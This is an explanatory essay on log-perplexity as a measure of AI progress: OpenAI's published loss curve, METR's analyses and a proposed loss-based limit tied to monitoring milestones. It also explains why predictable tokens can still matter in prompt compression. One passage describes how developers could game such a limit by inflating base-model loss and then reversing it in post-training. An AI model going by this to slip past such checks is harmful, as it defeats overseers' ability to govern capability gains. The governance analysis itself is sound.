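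Other forecasts don't use loss. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) compares two ways to forecast a benchmark score. One predicts the score directly from a model's release date or training computation. The other first predicts a general measure of ability, then uses an S-curve to convert it into a benchmark score. That measure is either an Elo rating, which comes from head-to-head comparisons between models, or the main factor common to many benchmarks. Outsiders can use both methods even for models whose developers keep their losses secret, as the leading American companies did until late 2026.

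### OpenAI's curve

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published the log-perplexity of 13 of its base models, from GPT-3.5 onwards, on private code from its own codebase. Pachocki argues that most techniques in modern AI are ways of "harnessing" the intelligence that comes from training a compressor, so progress in compression is the main thing to track. He acknowledges that publishing the numbers shows competitors where OpenAI stands, but thinks common safety measures are more urgent.

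overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main figures. As Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains, the logarithms are natural, so the perplexity is e raised to the number in the second column.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.69 |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.48 |
| Unnamed model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | about 0.76 | 2.14 |
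| Range in which Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 |

These perplexities are low because code is repetitive, and the differences between them look small. Log-perplexity fell by 0.15 from GPT-4 to the mathematics model, so the geometric mean of the token probabilities rose by 16%. Over a file of 1,000 tokens, that lowers the total surprisal by 150 nats and makes the whole file about 10⁶⁵ times as probable. This is one reason a small improvement per token could matter a great deal when a model has to write long programs or proofs without a mistake. The improvement could also come mostly from better guesses about variable names and formatting, since the average doesn't show which tokens improved.

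The link between loss and mathematical ability is based on timing. OpenAI's models began to produce major mathematical results when loss had reached a certain level, but reasoning training also improved over the same years. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. The range of 0.68 to 0.70 is therefore a guess about a part of the curve that no public model has reached, even if the loss itself turns out to be easy to forecast.

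Raschka calls log-perplexity a measure of next-token prediction and "not a task-solving success metric", but finds it fascinating how well it still matches models' apparent real-world performance. Across OpenAI's releases, the match is much better at the start and end than in the middle. GPT-5.2 was far more capable than GPT-4, released nearly three years earlier, but according to Mowshowitz it had almost the same loss. He concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer.

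The exception was GPT-4.5, from early 2025, whose loss was similar to the later GPT-5.5's. OpenAI evidently reached this loss by making a bigger model, then released several models with higher losses. A curve of loss against release date therefore reflects decisions about size and cost as well as the state of the art. Raschka would like to see the losses plotted against training computation, which would help separate the effect of better methods from that of bigger training runs.

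### Why the curve bends in 2026

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data in an analysis by Cotra and Denain. Log-perplexity falls by about 0.022 a year from 2022 and by about 0.156 a year after a break in February 2026, 7.1 times as fast. The fit leaves out OpenAI's newest internal model. METR puts the speed-up at between four and ten times, depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

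The earlier slope makes the first three years look steadier than they were. The fitted line falls by 0.022 a year, or about 0.07 between the end of 2022 and February 2026. But GPT-4, released in March 2023, was already 0.08 below GPT-3.5, so the line averages an early drop with a long period of little net change. If the trend started at GPT-4, the slope before 2026 would be shallower and the acceleration would look greater, even though the 2026 models would be the same.

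The shape could have several explanations other than faster research, the first of which is measurement error. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape is an artefact, and OpenAI acknowledges that its held-out dataset is small. Mowshowitz thinks an artefact is possible but unlikely. A small test set makes each score less certain, but all the models were predicting the same code, so much of the luck in choosing that code affects them equally. A run of several improving models would also be unlikely to arise by chance.

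The change of tokenizer with GPT-4o is a less likely explanation for the break. Suppose the new tokenizer cut OpenAI's code into 5% fewer tokens. A model that compressed the code as well as GPT-4 would then have a log-perplexity of 0.91/0.95, or 0.96. Without a correction, the newer models would look worse than they were, which would help explain the flat stretch after GPT-4. The tokenizer change would not explain a steep fall that began almost two years after GPT-4o came out, unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

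Training a model on more code would lower its perplexity on code, whether or not it improved at anything else. Among open-weight models, Ivanov found nearly the same relation between perplexity and ability whether he measured perplexity on code, web text or a miscellaneous mix. This makes the objection less worrying in general, but it doesn't show how OpenAI's own mix of training data changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2. OpenAI could settle that by publishing the same 13 losses on ordinary prose.

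Alternatively, the improvement may be real but have built up over years. In *gw's Shortform*, a thread on LessWrong, gw (2026) says it was widely known that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model codenamed Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On gw's account, OpenAI solved its pretraining problems, applied two years of ordinary improvements together, and then used newly available computing power for a few larger runs. The five to six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 would leave enough time for one such run, since outsiders estimate that the largest take three to four months. gw doesn't claim that this explanation is definitely true, but calls it the null hypothesis and criticises METR for leaving it out.

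The two accounts imply different rates of future progress. From GPT-3.5 at the end of 2022 to the 0.76 model about four years later, log-perplexity fell by 0.23, an average of roughly 0.06 a year. If 2026 was a year of catching up, the rate should drop back towards that average once the backlog is gone, and the step from 0.76 to 0.70 would take about a year. If research has become faster and the slope of 0.156 a year continues, the same step would take less than five months. At the rate METR found for 2022 to 2025, it would take almost three years. Pachocki's outlook is closer to the second account. He considers another "avalanche" of fundamental advances in pretraining conceivable as soon as 2027, according to overfeed.news.

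Anthropic's data offer a partial check. On 4 December 2026 Kaplan published the company's pretraining loss curve in reply to OpenAI's. METR then updated its analysis and, according to Techkoll, concluded that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly. Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026 while OpenAI's was fairly flat, which could account for some of the difference. This is roughly what one would expect if a backlog explained part of OpenAI's sudden drop. But the apparent speedup at Anthropic, which had no such long standstill, suggests that the backlog isn't the full explanation.

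### Capability gains at nearly the same loss

Kaplan considers pretraining loss an excellent research tool, for example for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he objects to using it to set a limit on development, because it misses much of what makes models capable. As Techkoll summarises his case, large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results, made models much more capable while their loss hardly changed.

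This is partly a matter of definition, since developers measure pretraining loss before reinforcement learning begins. But measuring the finished model on the same text wouldn't solve the problem because, as Pachocki also says, reasoning in steps doesn't lower perplexity. In a perplexity test, the model has to predict each token of a fixed text without writing out any working first. If the text contains "17 × 24 =", the score depends on the probability the model gives to "408" straight away. A reasoning model could write 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68, add them and get the right answer every time, but this wouldn't change its score.

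The clearest evidence that this matters comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI uses to combine results from many benchmarks on one scale. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress on most of its general measures of ability sped up around the time reasoning models arrived. Within a few months, developers used more reinforcement learning, and models began to produce reasoning tokens and used more computation to answer each question. The timing can't show how much each change contributed.

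One index in that analysis, based on the machine-learning benchmark WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. WeirdML V2 allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that reinforcement learning had not focused on such restricted conditions. The gains may depend heavily on the attempts and tools a test allows.

The date of the speed-up also differs between companies. A later post in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist started in 2024, separates the ECI trends of OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's best scores began to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, and Anthropic's did so in late 2025. nostalgebraist suspects that both companies went through the same change, large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, about a year apart. The table below lists these dates beside the losses.

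| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Capability trend roughly doubles | Mid-to-late 2024 | Late 2025 |
| Loss before 2026 | Fairly flat | Kept falling |
| Loss in 2026 | Falls much faster | Seems to fall faster, less clearly |

The capabilities of OpenAI's models began to improve faster while their loss was flat, more than a year before the loss began to fall quickly. Someone who could see only the loss would have seen almost none of the models' progress in 2024 and 2025.

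In 2026, by contrast, loss suddenly fell much faster, but neither ECI nor METR's own capability index shows capabilities speeding up again at that point. In a research note published on 5 December and described by Techkoll, METR's Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich propose that this is because models differ both in how well they predict a single token and in how effectively they use many output tokens to solve a problem. Log-perplexity measures only the first ability, while the two indices reflect both because they let models write as much as is useful.

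Suppose an index rises by 15 points a year. In 2024 and 2025, 13 of each year's points might come from better use of output tokens and 2 from better prediction. In 2026 the proportions might be reversed. The index would climb at a constant rate throughout, while the loss would barely fall at first and then fall steeply.

This would reconcile the curves, but it requires a coincidence, because gains from one source have to slow by about as much as gains from the other speed up. There is some reason to expect such a trade-off, since a company can shift its limited computing power and staff between pretraining and reinforcement learning, but the note doesn't establish that OpenAI did so. METR presents this explanation as a hypothesis that has had less review than its full reports. Benchmarks that make models answer without writing out any steps could test it. If the hypothesis is right, OpenAI's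 scores on those benchmarks should bend upwards in 2026, as its loss curve bends downwards.

A simpler possibility is that loss on private code doesn't translate into index points at a constant rate. On the S-curve above, the same reduction in loss corresponded to gains of anywhere from 8 to 29 points. If loss began falling faster along a flat part of such a curve, the scores could change very little.

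### What a limit on perplexity would do

Pachocki wants AI developers to use the measure to help decide when to slow down. As Kaplan describes the proposal, companies would adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements. Each company would commit not to cross a limit until it had reached a particular milestone in its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour. *OpenAI dévoile ses chiffres internes* (Aubard, 2026) also reports that perplexity would be one indicator among several. The question is how much a limit on loss alone would slow AI development.

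Ivanov estimated this from 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. For each, he measured the base model's log-perplexity, corrected for its tokenizer, and looked up the ECI score of the post-trained version. He then fitted a linear equation:

ECI = constant + (coefficient × log-perplexity of the base model) + 6.9 × (release date in years)

The last term means that, of two models with equally good base models, one released a year later scores 6.9 points higher on average. The best open-weight models as a group improved by 13.3 points a year over the same era, so the first figure is 52% of the second, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. By this estimate, about half of the progress would have happened without any improvement in base-model perplexity.

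If the result carries over to the leading companies, a perplexity limit could at most roughly halve the speed of progress, so a gain that now takes one year would take almost two. The confidence interval for that time runs from 16 months to just under three years. Ivanov points out that the proposal could still be good, since half speed might be the right amount of slowing.

The equation fits well, with an R² of 0.90, but the date term includes everything that improves over time and doesn't show up in perplexity. Better post-training is the obvious candidate. Training data that resemble the benchmarks would also count, as would learning from the answers of stronger closed models, which a limit on those models might also slow. Random error in the perplexity measurements would tend to make the estimate too high. The regression would understate the effect of perplexity and attribute some of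 it to the date, because newer models usually have lower perplexities. Ivanov found nearly the same result with three different sets of text, so this is less of a concern. Restricting the data to one developer's models could change the estimate more, though 52% stayed within the error bars.

Other considerations suggest that 52% is too low for a world with a limit. The developers of the 19 models were free to improve their base models and presumably put much of their effort into doing so. A company that had reached its limit would move those people and computers to post-training and to longer reasoning when the model is used. For OpenAI, for example, a limit in 2023 at about GPT-4's loss might have stopped GPT-4.5, but it would have allowed most of the company's progress up to GPT-5.2, including the whole shift to reasoning models.

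It is unclear how long such progress can continue on a fixed base model. Raschka thinks pretraining gives a model its knowledge, post-training gives it access to that knowledge, and the surrounding software (the "harness") lets it apply what it knows. If so, the gains from post-training should eventually run out, and a limit on loss would become tighter with time. Ivanov's data cover 18 months, which is too short to show whether that happens, and a straight line can't represent gains that level off.

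In early 2025, Caputo warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that the major jurisdictions were preparing rules on the assumption that more advanced AI would come from larger-scale pretraining. Companies were meanwhile turning to reasoning at the time of use. Caputo also cited growing evidence that pretraining might be "hitting a wall". OpenAI's pretraining losses in 2026 show that it wasn't, or at least that any slowdown was temporary. His concern about the rules also applies to a perplexity limit, because a rule based only on pretraining can miss large gains made elsewhere.

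A limit on loss does, however, have an advantage over a limit on training computation. If a better training method reaches the same loss with half the computation, a company under a computation limit can use it to build a stronger model without breaking any rule. A loss limit would hold the company to the same quality of prediction as before. Tenobrus of METR, whom Mowshowitz quotes, considers perplexity a much better basis for limits than computation because greater efficiency appears to be a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research. Cotra also calls perplexity a natural metric for limits in many possible schemes.

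Another advantage is that developers can check loss early. They routinely use small training runs to forecast the loss of a large one, so they could often tell in advance whether a planned model would cross a limit. They can also check the loss during the run. They can't run most tests of dangerous abilities until a model can follow instructions and use tools, and by then they have already paid for the training.

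A joint limit would still need a common scale. OpenAI and Anthropic measured their losses on different data, so a log-perplexity of 0.70 on OpenAI's code does not correspond to any particular value on Anthropic's curve. Mowshowitz suggests starting with each company's progress relative to its own earlier models. That would be enough to notice an acceleration. A joint limit would require either the same held-out text, kept out of all the companies' training data for years, or a way to decide which values on separate datasets represent equal ability.

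A limit would also give companies a reason to raise their measured loss. At present, developers that publish perplexity want a low number, and the usual precautions guard against leaked test text and other ways of making a model look better. To stay within a limit, a company might train a base model to avoid certain symbols or spread its probabilities too widely, then reverse this in post-training. Ivanov's result assumes that nobody does this. A verifier would need access to the base model and its training process, and would also have to test whether the finished model's abilities were plausible for the reported loss.

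## Why a predictable token can still be the one a task needs

Suppose someone shows a language model a medicine label that reads "If the seal is broken, do not use" and asks whether the tablets are safe to take if the seal is broken. The answer depends on the word "not". But a model trained on many such labels will give "not" a high probability after "If the seal is broken, do". If that probability is 0.95, the surprisal is only 0.07 bits.

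Surprisal depends on the text before a token. Task importance depends on what happens to the answer without the token:

surprisal of token t = −log₂ q(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁)

task importance of token t = Σ P(y | question, text) log₂ [P(y | question, text) / P(y | question, text without t)], summed over all answers y

The second formula is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the model's answers with and without the token. Suppose the model answers "no" to the safety question with probability 0.99 when it has the full label, and 0.10 when "not" is missing. The importance of "not" is then 3.2 bits, more than forty times its surprisal.

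Changing a token can have a different effect from deleting it. Deleting the "3" might make the model reply that the label gives no dose, while changing it to an "8" would make the model confidently give a dangerous dose.

A related measure averages over all the labels that could have been on the packet. Writing H for entropy, it is the information that a token carries about the answer when everything else is known:

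I(token; answer | rest, question) = H(answer | rest, question) − H(answer | rest, question, token)

Surprisal and importance can occur in any combination:

| | Low surprisal | High surprisal |
|---|---|---|
| High importance | "not" in "do not use" | "3" in "Take 3 tablets a day" |
| Low importance | "of" in "out of reach of children" | "7KX92Q" |

A batch number of six random letters and digits on a medicine label has a surprisal of 31 bits, but a patient asking about the dose doesn't need it. If the patient asks whether the packet is part of a recall, the batch number becomes the most important thing on the label and the dose no longer matters. The surprisals are the same in both cases as long as the question comes after the label. If the question comes first and names the batch, as in "Is batch 7KX92Q part of the recall?", the batch number on the label becomes easy to predict, so its surprisal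 drops even though the answer depends on it.

### The case for deleting what a reader can restore

Prompt compression shortens the text given to a model, and several methods do this by deleting the tokens with the lowest surprisal. The argument for them is that a reader can restore a predictable token from the rest of the text, so deleting it loses nothing. Anyone who sees "Keep out of reach children" can put back the "of". The argument has a mathematical form:

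I(token; answer | rest, question) ≤ H(token | rest, question)

On average, a token can't add more information about the answer than the reader lacks about the token. If the rest of the text determines the token, the token adds none. This is true for any question, so a compressor could safely delete such tokens without knowing what anyone will ask.

Shannon's guessing game is the best demonstration that predictable text can be restored. Dashes replace the letters a subject guesses correctly, and the subject's identical twin could restore the whole passage from this reduced text by making the same guesses. Restoration can also use the text that follows a gap. When Shannon had a subject guess a sample backwards, the first guess was right for 66 of about 100 letters, compared with 70 going forwards.

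Keeping the surprising parts of a text often preserves its negations. Shannon's passage began "The room was not very light", and the subject failed to guess any of the three letters of "not". The "not" on the medicine label could be dropped because it belongs to a stock phrase and is therefore easy to predict.

### Where restoration fails

The twin has two kinds of help that a model reading a shortened prompt lacks. A dash marks every letter the twin has to supply, and the reduced text contains the correct letter wherever the twin would guess wrong. A shortened prompt usually doesn't mark where words were removed. "If the seal is broken, do use" reads oddly, but it looks like a complete sentence even though "not" is missing.

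A method that deletes every token with a probability above 0.9 would turn both "do not use" and "do use" into "do use", so even a perfect reader couldn't be certain which was the original. A perfect reader who knew the deletion rule would still guess "not", because it is so common in that position. An ordinary language model takes the prompt as written, so deleting "not" can matter a great deal even though its surprisal is only 0.07 bits. The inequality above concerns the information available to a perfect reader, while the 3.2 bits measure the effect on an actual model.

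Sometimes a reader can also restore any one of several deleted tokens, but not all of them together. Suppose the label gives the dose twice. Each "3" is certain given the other, so a method that scores each token against all the rest of the text could delete both, and the dose would be lost. Left-to-right surprisal avoids this mistake because the first "3" is hard to predict and therefore stays. But it calculates each probability from the original text, before anything is deleted. If the method then deletes half of that text, the reader has to predict the missing tokens from the other half, and may be much less certain of them.

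Testing task importance one token at a time has the same weakness. Deleting either "3" alone leaves the answer unchanged, so both seem unimportant. Only deleting them together shows that the answer needs one of them. A text of n tokens has 2ⁿ possible sets of deletions, so testing them all is feasible only for very short texts.

Losing a token with low surprisal can also create a large risk. Suppose a medical form has the entry "Allergic to penicillin: no", and 95% of patients have "no" there. The word has a surprisal of 0.07 bits. If it is missing, a doctor who guesses "no" has a 5% chance of being wrong. Suppose also that giving penicillin to an allergic patient is 100 times as bad as using a less suitable drug. The expected harm of relying on the guess is 0.05 × 100 = 5, compared with 1 for the other drug, so the doctor should avoid penicillin unless the form says "no".

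If the doctor knew that the method never deletes a "yes", they could read the blank as a "no". Without that knowledge, the risk of a mistake grows with each blank. Twenty independent entries, each with a probability of 0.95, have a total surprisal of only 1.5 bits, but a reader who fills in the most likely value each time has a 36% chance of getting the whole form right.

High surprisal doesn't reliably show that a token matters either, because the inequality sets only an upper limit. The batch number could provide up to 31 bits about an answer, but for most questions it provides none. A compressor that keeps only the few tokens with the highest surprisal would keep the batch number and delete "not".

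### Is the number in "The farmer has 15 apples" predictable?

*The Perplexity Paradox* (Johnson, 2026) uses the sentence "The farmer has 15 apples" to explain why compression harms mathematical problems. According to Johnson, language models learn the pattern of such sentences, so they can easily predict the number. Compression then deletes "15", although the problem can't be solved without it.

This combines two predictions: that a number comes next, and which number it is. Suppose that after "The farmer has", a model gives a total probability of 0.9 to all numbers, and that 15 accounts for 2% of this:

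q(15) = q(number) × q(15 given a number) = 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.018

surprisal of "15" = 0.15 + 5.6 = 5.8 bits

The pattern makes it easy to predict that a number will follow, so that part adds only 0.15 bits of surprisal. Nearly all the surprisal comes from the value, which the pattern does little to predict. A perplexity-based compressor scores the actual token, so it would use a probability of 0.018, equivalent to a choice among 56 equally likely candidates. In Johnson's data, the tokens that compression removed had an average perplexity of about 2, so a compressor that deleted only tokens like those would keep "15".

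Johnson also measured the perplexity of different kinds of token:

| | Mean perplexity | Standard deviation | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 9,195 | 58,973 | 54 |
| Content words | 11,697 | 108,283 | 105 |

The data don't show that numbers are easier to predict than content words, although Johnson takes the lower mean for numbers as support for the claim. The difference in means is about 2,500, with a standard error of about 13,300. The means are also a poor guide to typical tokens, since a single number with a perplexity of 400,000 would account for four-fifths of the average for numbers. Averaging surprisals would have given such a token much less influence. The table also combines code with reasoning problems, although the claim is only about reasoning problems.

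Some numbers are predictable. If a problem mentions 15 apples twice, the second "15" may have a probability of 0.9 or more, and a reader can recover it from the first. The result of a calculation is also predictable to a model that can do the calculation.

Losing part of a number is a greater danger. A tokenizer may split "4,000" into "4", a comma and "000". Because people often write round numbers, "000" might have a probability of 0.7 after "4,", which is a surprisal of about half a bit. Deleting it could make the number a thousand times smaller. Small words can matter as much. In "4 boxes with 6 pencils in each", "each" is fairly easy to predict, but it shows that the numbers should be multiplied. So compression can delete what a problem depends on, but the "15" is a poor example of this.

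### Measuring distortion by the answer

Surprisal doesn't measure a text's meaning, and the theory it comes from leaves meaning out deliberately. Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, calls the meaning of messages "irrelevant to the engineering problem". A telegraph has to work for any message someone might send, because its designers don't know in advance which one it will be. With lossless coding, the receiver gets the exact text and so can answer any question that could be answered from the original.

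Deleting tokens without a way to restore them is lossy coding, like saving a photograph at lower quality. Shannon allowed for this too, describing the aim of communication as reproducing a message "either exactly or approximately". An approximate copy requires a decision about which errors are acceptable. Rate-distortion theory, which Shannon introduced in 1959, puts this decision into a measure of distortion. For a photograph, the measure might be the average squared difference between the original pixels and the copy's. The rate is the length of the code relative to the original. The theory then asks how good the copy can be at each rate:

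D*(R) = the lowest average distortion that any code can achieve with a rate of at most R

How much a missing token matters depends on how distortion is measured. If distortion is the number of missing tokens, losing "not" from the medicine label is a minor error, and losing the batch number, which takes up several tokens, is a larger one. If distortion is the number of wrong answers to the patient's questions, only the loss of "not" adds to it.

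Nagle, Girish and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Limits of Prompt Compression*, apply the theory to prompts in this way. Their rate is the length of the shortened prompt divided by the length of the original. Their distortion is either a simple count of wrong answers or the log loss on the correct answer:

log loss = −log P(correct answer | shortened prompt, question)

This is a surprisal too, but of the answer instead of the prompt.

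In the usual theory, engineers can design both the encoder and the decoder. Here the decoder is a finished language model, and only the compressor can change. To find the best possible trade-off, Nagle and colleagues put a price λ on length. For each prompt, they choose the shortened version with the lowest value of

distortion + λ × (length of shortened prompt / length of original)

A larger penalty on length favours shorter prompts, and trying all penalties gives the whole curve. But the model has to answer the question from every possible shortened prompt, and with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens there are already about a billion two-token prompts. Nagle and colleagues therefore used strings of four to ten zeros and ones, in which each bit had a 90% chance of repeating the one before. A repeated bit has a surprisal of 0.15 bits, and a changed bit has a surprisal of 3.3 bits.

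One of the paper's strings is 1100111100. Deleting every bit that matches the one before it leaves 1010. The table shows how these deletions would affect the correct answers to the paper's seven questions.

| Question | Answer for 1100111100 | Answer for 1010 |
|---|---|---|
| How many changes between 0 and 1? | 3 | 3 |
| What is the most likely next bit? | 0 | 0 |
| How many 1s? | 6 | 2 |
| How many 0s? | 4 | 2 |
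| How long is the longest run of one symbol? | 4 | 1 |
| Is the number of 1s odd? | No | No |
| Is the string a palindrome? | No | No |

Counting the changes works for any string because the changes are exactly the surprising bits. Predicting the next bit also works, because the shortened string always ends in the same bit as the original. The counts and the longest run come out wrong because they depend on the repeated bits, and the last two answers are right by luck.

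The experiments support this. Nagle and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 7 billion parameters to answer the questions and tested it on 200 strings per question. On the question about changes, compression methods based on surprisal did well without using the question. Over all seven questions, most existing methods were far from the theoretical limit. The best was a new method, Adaptive QuerySelect, which uses the question and deletes more from some prompts than from others. It was the only one to beat the best possible compressor that doesn't use the question.

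A compressor that sees the question may end up doing part of the task. When Nagle and colleagues trained their compressor on the palindrome question, they used the shortest palindrome they could make from the string as the target output whenever the right answer was "yes". The compressor has to recognise palindromes to learn this. This is fine if only the final answer matters, but some of the gain comes from the compressor doing work that the language model would otherwise do.

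Nagle and colleagues also tested ten English sentences of up to 15 tokens, with four questions on each. The best shortened versions led to much better answers than the full sentences. They had about 70% fewer tokens when each question could have its own version, and about 40% fewer when one version had to work for all four questions. The search for these versions used the correct answers, which a real compressor wouldn't have. But the result shows that the full text isn't always the best prompt for a given model.

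### The information bottleneck

The information bottleneck, which Tishby and colleagues proposed in 2000, is another way to decide what to keep. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, describe it as a trade-off between compression and the information kept about a relevant variable. If M is the shortened text, the aim is to choose M so that this quantity is as low as possible:

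I(text; M) − β × I(M; answer)

The first term is how much information M carries about the original text, which should be small. The second is how much it carries about the answer, which should be large, and β is the weight given to that information. Suppose the label could give any of four equally likely doses, and the question is about the dose. Keeping the dose adds 2 bits to both amounts and changes the total by 2 − 2β, so it is worthwhile if β is above 1. Keeping the batch number adds 31 bits to the first term and nothing to the second, so it is never worthwhile.

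Now suppose the question is whether the packet is part of a recall that affects half of all batches. The answer contains one bit of information, so the ideal M would be a single bit meaning "recalled" or "not recalled". A method that can only delete tokens has to keep the whole batch number.

The bottleneck assumes a reader who uses M as well as possible. An actual model's average log loss on the answer is the sum of the entropy, which here is the uncertainty that remains for a perfect reader, and a divergence, which is the extra loss from interpreting M imperfectly. Deleting "not" from the label adds little to the entropy, since a perfect reader would almost always put the word back, but it adds a lot to the divergence. A compressor can therefore keep nearly all the relevant information and still produce a prompt that the model interprets incorrectly.

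### Separating structure from noise

Surprisal doesn't distinguish random tokens from those that follow a pattern the model hasn't learned. Finzi and colleagues separate the two with a quantity they call epiplexity. They limit computing time and look for the program that gives the shortest two-part code, counting both the program and the compressed data.

The length of the best program is the epiplexity, the amount of structure that an observer with that much computing time can extract. The rest is the time-bounded entropy, which looks random to this observer. A configuration file full of random access keys has a lot of entropy and almost no epiplexity, because a model can learn what a key looks like but not which characters come next.

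The time limit matters because some patterns take too much computation to find. Finzi and colleagues demonstrate this with rows of 64 cells, each either on or off. At each step, a fixed rule updates every cell based on its own state and the states of its two neighbours. The researchers gave language models the starting row and had them predict the row after 48 steps.

| Rule | Behaviour | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
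|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Periodic | Little | Little |
| 30 | Looks random | As much as possible | None |
| 54 | Complex but partly predictable | Some | Much |

All three rules are equally short, and a program that applied them step by step would predict every cell. The models couldn't do that for rule 30 with the computation they had, so its output was noise to them. They learned rule 54 slowly but steadily, which suggests its output had structure to learn.

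Real data also differ in how much structure they contain. Finzi and colleagues compared web text, chess games and small images. The images contained the most information in total but the least structure, with random pixel detail making up over 99% of their information. Text contained the most structure, though structure was still only a tiny fraction of its total information.

A model's final log-loss corresponds only to the time-bounded entropy, so two models trained on different data can reach the same loss after learning very different amounts. In one experiment, models learned from chess games written with either the moves or the final position first. Working out the moves from the final position is harder, so putting the position first gave a higher loss, but it also gave higher epiplexity. The models trained on that order did as well as the others on chess puzzles and clearly better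 at judging which side was ahead.

Epiplexity describes whole datasets, so we can't use it to decide whether to keep a particular token. Finzi and colleagues also stress that it measures structure whether or not a task needs that structure. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) examines an approximation of epiplexity that can serve as a training goal, and finds that a criterion for extracting structure doesn't necessarily yield useful structure.

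Noise can also be useful. A list of random batch numbers has almost no epiplexity, because it contains no pattern to learn. But a patient checking whether a packet has been recalled needs the batch number more than anything else on the label.

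## Deleting predictable tokens from prompts

Long prompts cost money and take time to process, so developers have looked for ways to shorten them without changing the model's answers. Some methods delete the tokens with the lowest surprisal, which also tests whether surprisal is a good measure of a token's importance to the task. If it is, a model should answer almost as well from the shortened prompt as from the full one, and better than from a prompt with the same number of tokens deleted at random.

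### Selective Context

Li, Dong and colleagues (2023) introduced a method called Selective Context in *Compressing Context to Enhance Inference Efficiency of Large Language Models*. They expected that a model could do without the ordinary redundancy of language, such as a reply that repeats the words of the question, and without text stating facts it had already learned in training.

A small language model first calculates the surprisal of each token. The method then joins the tokens of each noun phrase into one unit and adds up their surprisals, while other words stay separate. Finally, it ranks the units and deletes those below a chosen percentile. The medicine label might get these scores:

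| Unit | Surprisal, bits | At the 50th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| If | 3.0 | Kept |
| the seal | 6.5 | Kept |
| is | 0.4 | Deleted |
| broken | 1.5 | Kept |
| do | 1.2 | Kept |
| not | 0.07 | Deleted |
| use | 1.0 | Deleted |

The result is "If the seal broken do". The unimportant "the" survives because it belongs to a noun phrase with a high total, while "not" is deleted because it is scored alone, at 0.07 bits. Long phrases are more likely to survive for the same reason. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, deleting half of the units removed only 42.7% of the tokens.

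They tested the method on news articles, academic papers and chatbot conversations, using models from 2023. The table shows how closely each model's answers from the shortened texts matched its answers from the full texts, measured by BLEU, which counts shared word sequences and has a maximum of 1.

| Share deleted | Random deletion | Selective Context |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.437 | 0.527 |
| 50% | 0.283 | 0.350 |
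| 80% | 0.156 | 0.160 |

Deleting by surprisal is clearly better than deleting at random at the first two levels, but the difference almost disappears at 80%. More of it remains on BERTScore, which compares meanings. Li and colleagues also write that deleting half of a text by surprisal preserves more than deleting 20% at random. In their table, this is true only on BERTScore, by 0.900 to 0.899. Random deletion of 20% scores much higher on BLEU.

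A similarity score has the same weakness as an average over tokens, since an answer can match the original in every word except the dose. Li and colleagues therefore also checked 200 answers by hand at each level of deletion. With half of the text deleted, 3.8% of the statements in the answers had no support in the answer generated from the full text. With 80% deleted, 8.6% had no support, and the model declined to answer 27 of the 200 questions.

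### A budget for each part of the prompt

Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *LLMLingua*, also deleted predictable tokens, but added rules about where to delete them. They divide a prompt into an instruction, some worked examples and the question. By default the instruction keeps 85% of its tokens and the question 90%, because the answer depends on them directly. The examples get what is left:

share of examples kept = (target length − 0.85 × instruction − 0.9 × question) / length of examples

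Suppose a prompt has 100 tokens of instruction, 100 of question and 1,800 of examples, and the target is 400 tokens. If the instruction keeps 85 tokens and the question keeps 90, the examples can keep 400 − 85 − 90 = 225, or 12.5% of their tokens.

The method first ranks whole examples by perplexity and keeps those with the highest, up to twice the allowance (450 tokens here). It then splits the remaining prompt into segments of 100 tokens and deletes the most predictable tokens in each. The small model scores each segment with the shortened versions of the earlier segments as context. This helps preserve a dose that appears twice, because if the first "3" has been deleted, the second is no longer easy to predict and is kept. It doesn't help if both are in the same segment, because the first "3" is still in the context when the small model scores the second.

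The table shows results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with GPT-3.5 answering.

| Prompt | Tokens | Correct, % |
|---|---|---|
| All worked examples | 2,366 | 78.85 |
| One worked example, uncompressed | 422 | 77.10 |
| LLMLingua | 446 | 79.08 |
| LLMLingua | 117 | 77.33 |
| Selective Context | 452 | 53.98 |
| Selective Context | 157 | 44.20 |
| No worked examples | 11 | 48.75 |

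LLMLingua removed 95% of the tokens with a loss of 1.5 points. But one complete worked example does almost as well as all of them, so most of the deleted text added little. The token counts evidently exclude the problem, since 11 tokens are too few to state one. The result therefore shows that worked examples are highly compressible, but it provides little evidence about deleting predictable tokens from the problem the model has to solve.

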